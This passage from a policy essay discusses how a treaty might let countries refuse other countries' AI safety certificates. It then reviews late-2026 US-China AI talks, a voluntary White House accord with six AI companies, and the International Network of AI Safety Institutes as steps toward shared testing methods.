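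A treaty could deal with this by fixing when a refusal takes effect: "A country may refuse certificates issued by another country if it publishes its reasons and gives three months' notice. The refusal applies only to harm that begins after the notice expires." During the notice period, developers could seek another certificate or withdraw their model from B. A panel could hear complaints that B was only protecting its own companies. Countries like D that cannot test models could adopt B's refusals, much as some governments suspend flights after others do.

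The clause does not help victims of the first accident, which may be how B discovers that F's tests are poor. For that accident, the certificate should lose its effect if F did not carry out the tests the treaty requires, even if B had not given notice. Peer reviews would help find lax regulators earlier. Combining public reviews with a right to refuse in advance therefore seems the most workable approach, though developers would value it less than a certificate that no country could question.

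### Where cooperation stands in late 2026

No international body can currently issue a certificate that would limit a developer's liability in court. The closest political talks are between the United States and China. In September their governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release. The two governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the time of the agreement, President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

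Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in major military decisions, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that they planned to meet next in Miami in mid-December. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks. Neither account mentions common standards, certificates or damages. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

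Shared testing methods would be a useful start, because a regulator cannot sensibly accept another country's results without knowing how that country tested. But sharing methods would not oblige a court in either country to do anything.

The White House accord of 29 September covers companies and is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, independent outside evaluation and oversight by a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the one-page document names no auditors, sets no detailed technical standards and creates no government certification process. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, adds that it specifies no single testing method. The companies do not have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign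 White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

An American court might admit such an audit as evidence of care. The accord could also hurt a company that signed it, since claimants could argue that skipping a promised audit was careless. A court in B would have no reason to treat the audit differently from any other report a developer had paid for. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and a treaty body might one day adopt some of them, which would bring risks of capture.

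Government testers have come closest to common methods. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed in December 2025 to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its members have tested models jointly, and their first exercise raised the problem that small differences in method can change the results. China was not among the founders, so the network could not by itself cover all the leading developers.

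If the institutes agreed on methods, each could accept the others' test reports, as electrical certifiers do. Parliaments would then have to decide what those reports prove in court. The institutes might not want their reports used this way, because a certificate that limits damages would bring their tests into every major lawsuit, and most institutes depend on developers' cooperation for access.

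Tran suggests that a sudden crisis may briefly lead countries to see that acting alone is not enough, as financial crises did in the case of the International Monetary Fund. But negotiating a treaty can take longer than that. Governments took nearly eight years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to adopt a convention on hijacked aircraft.
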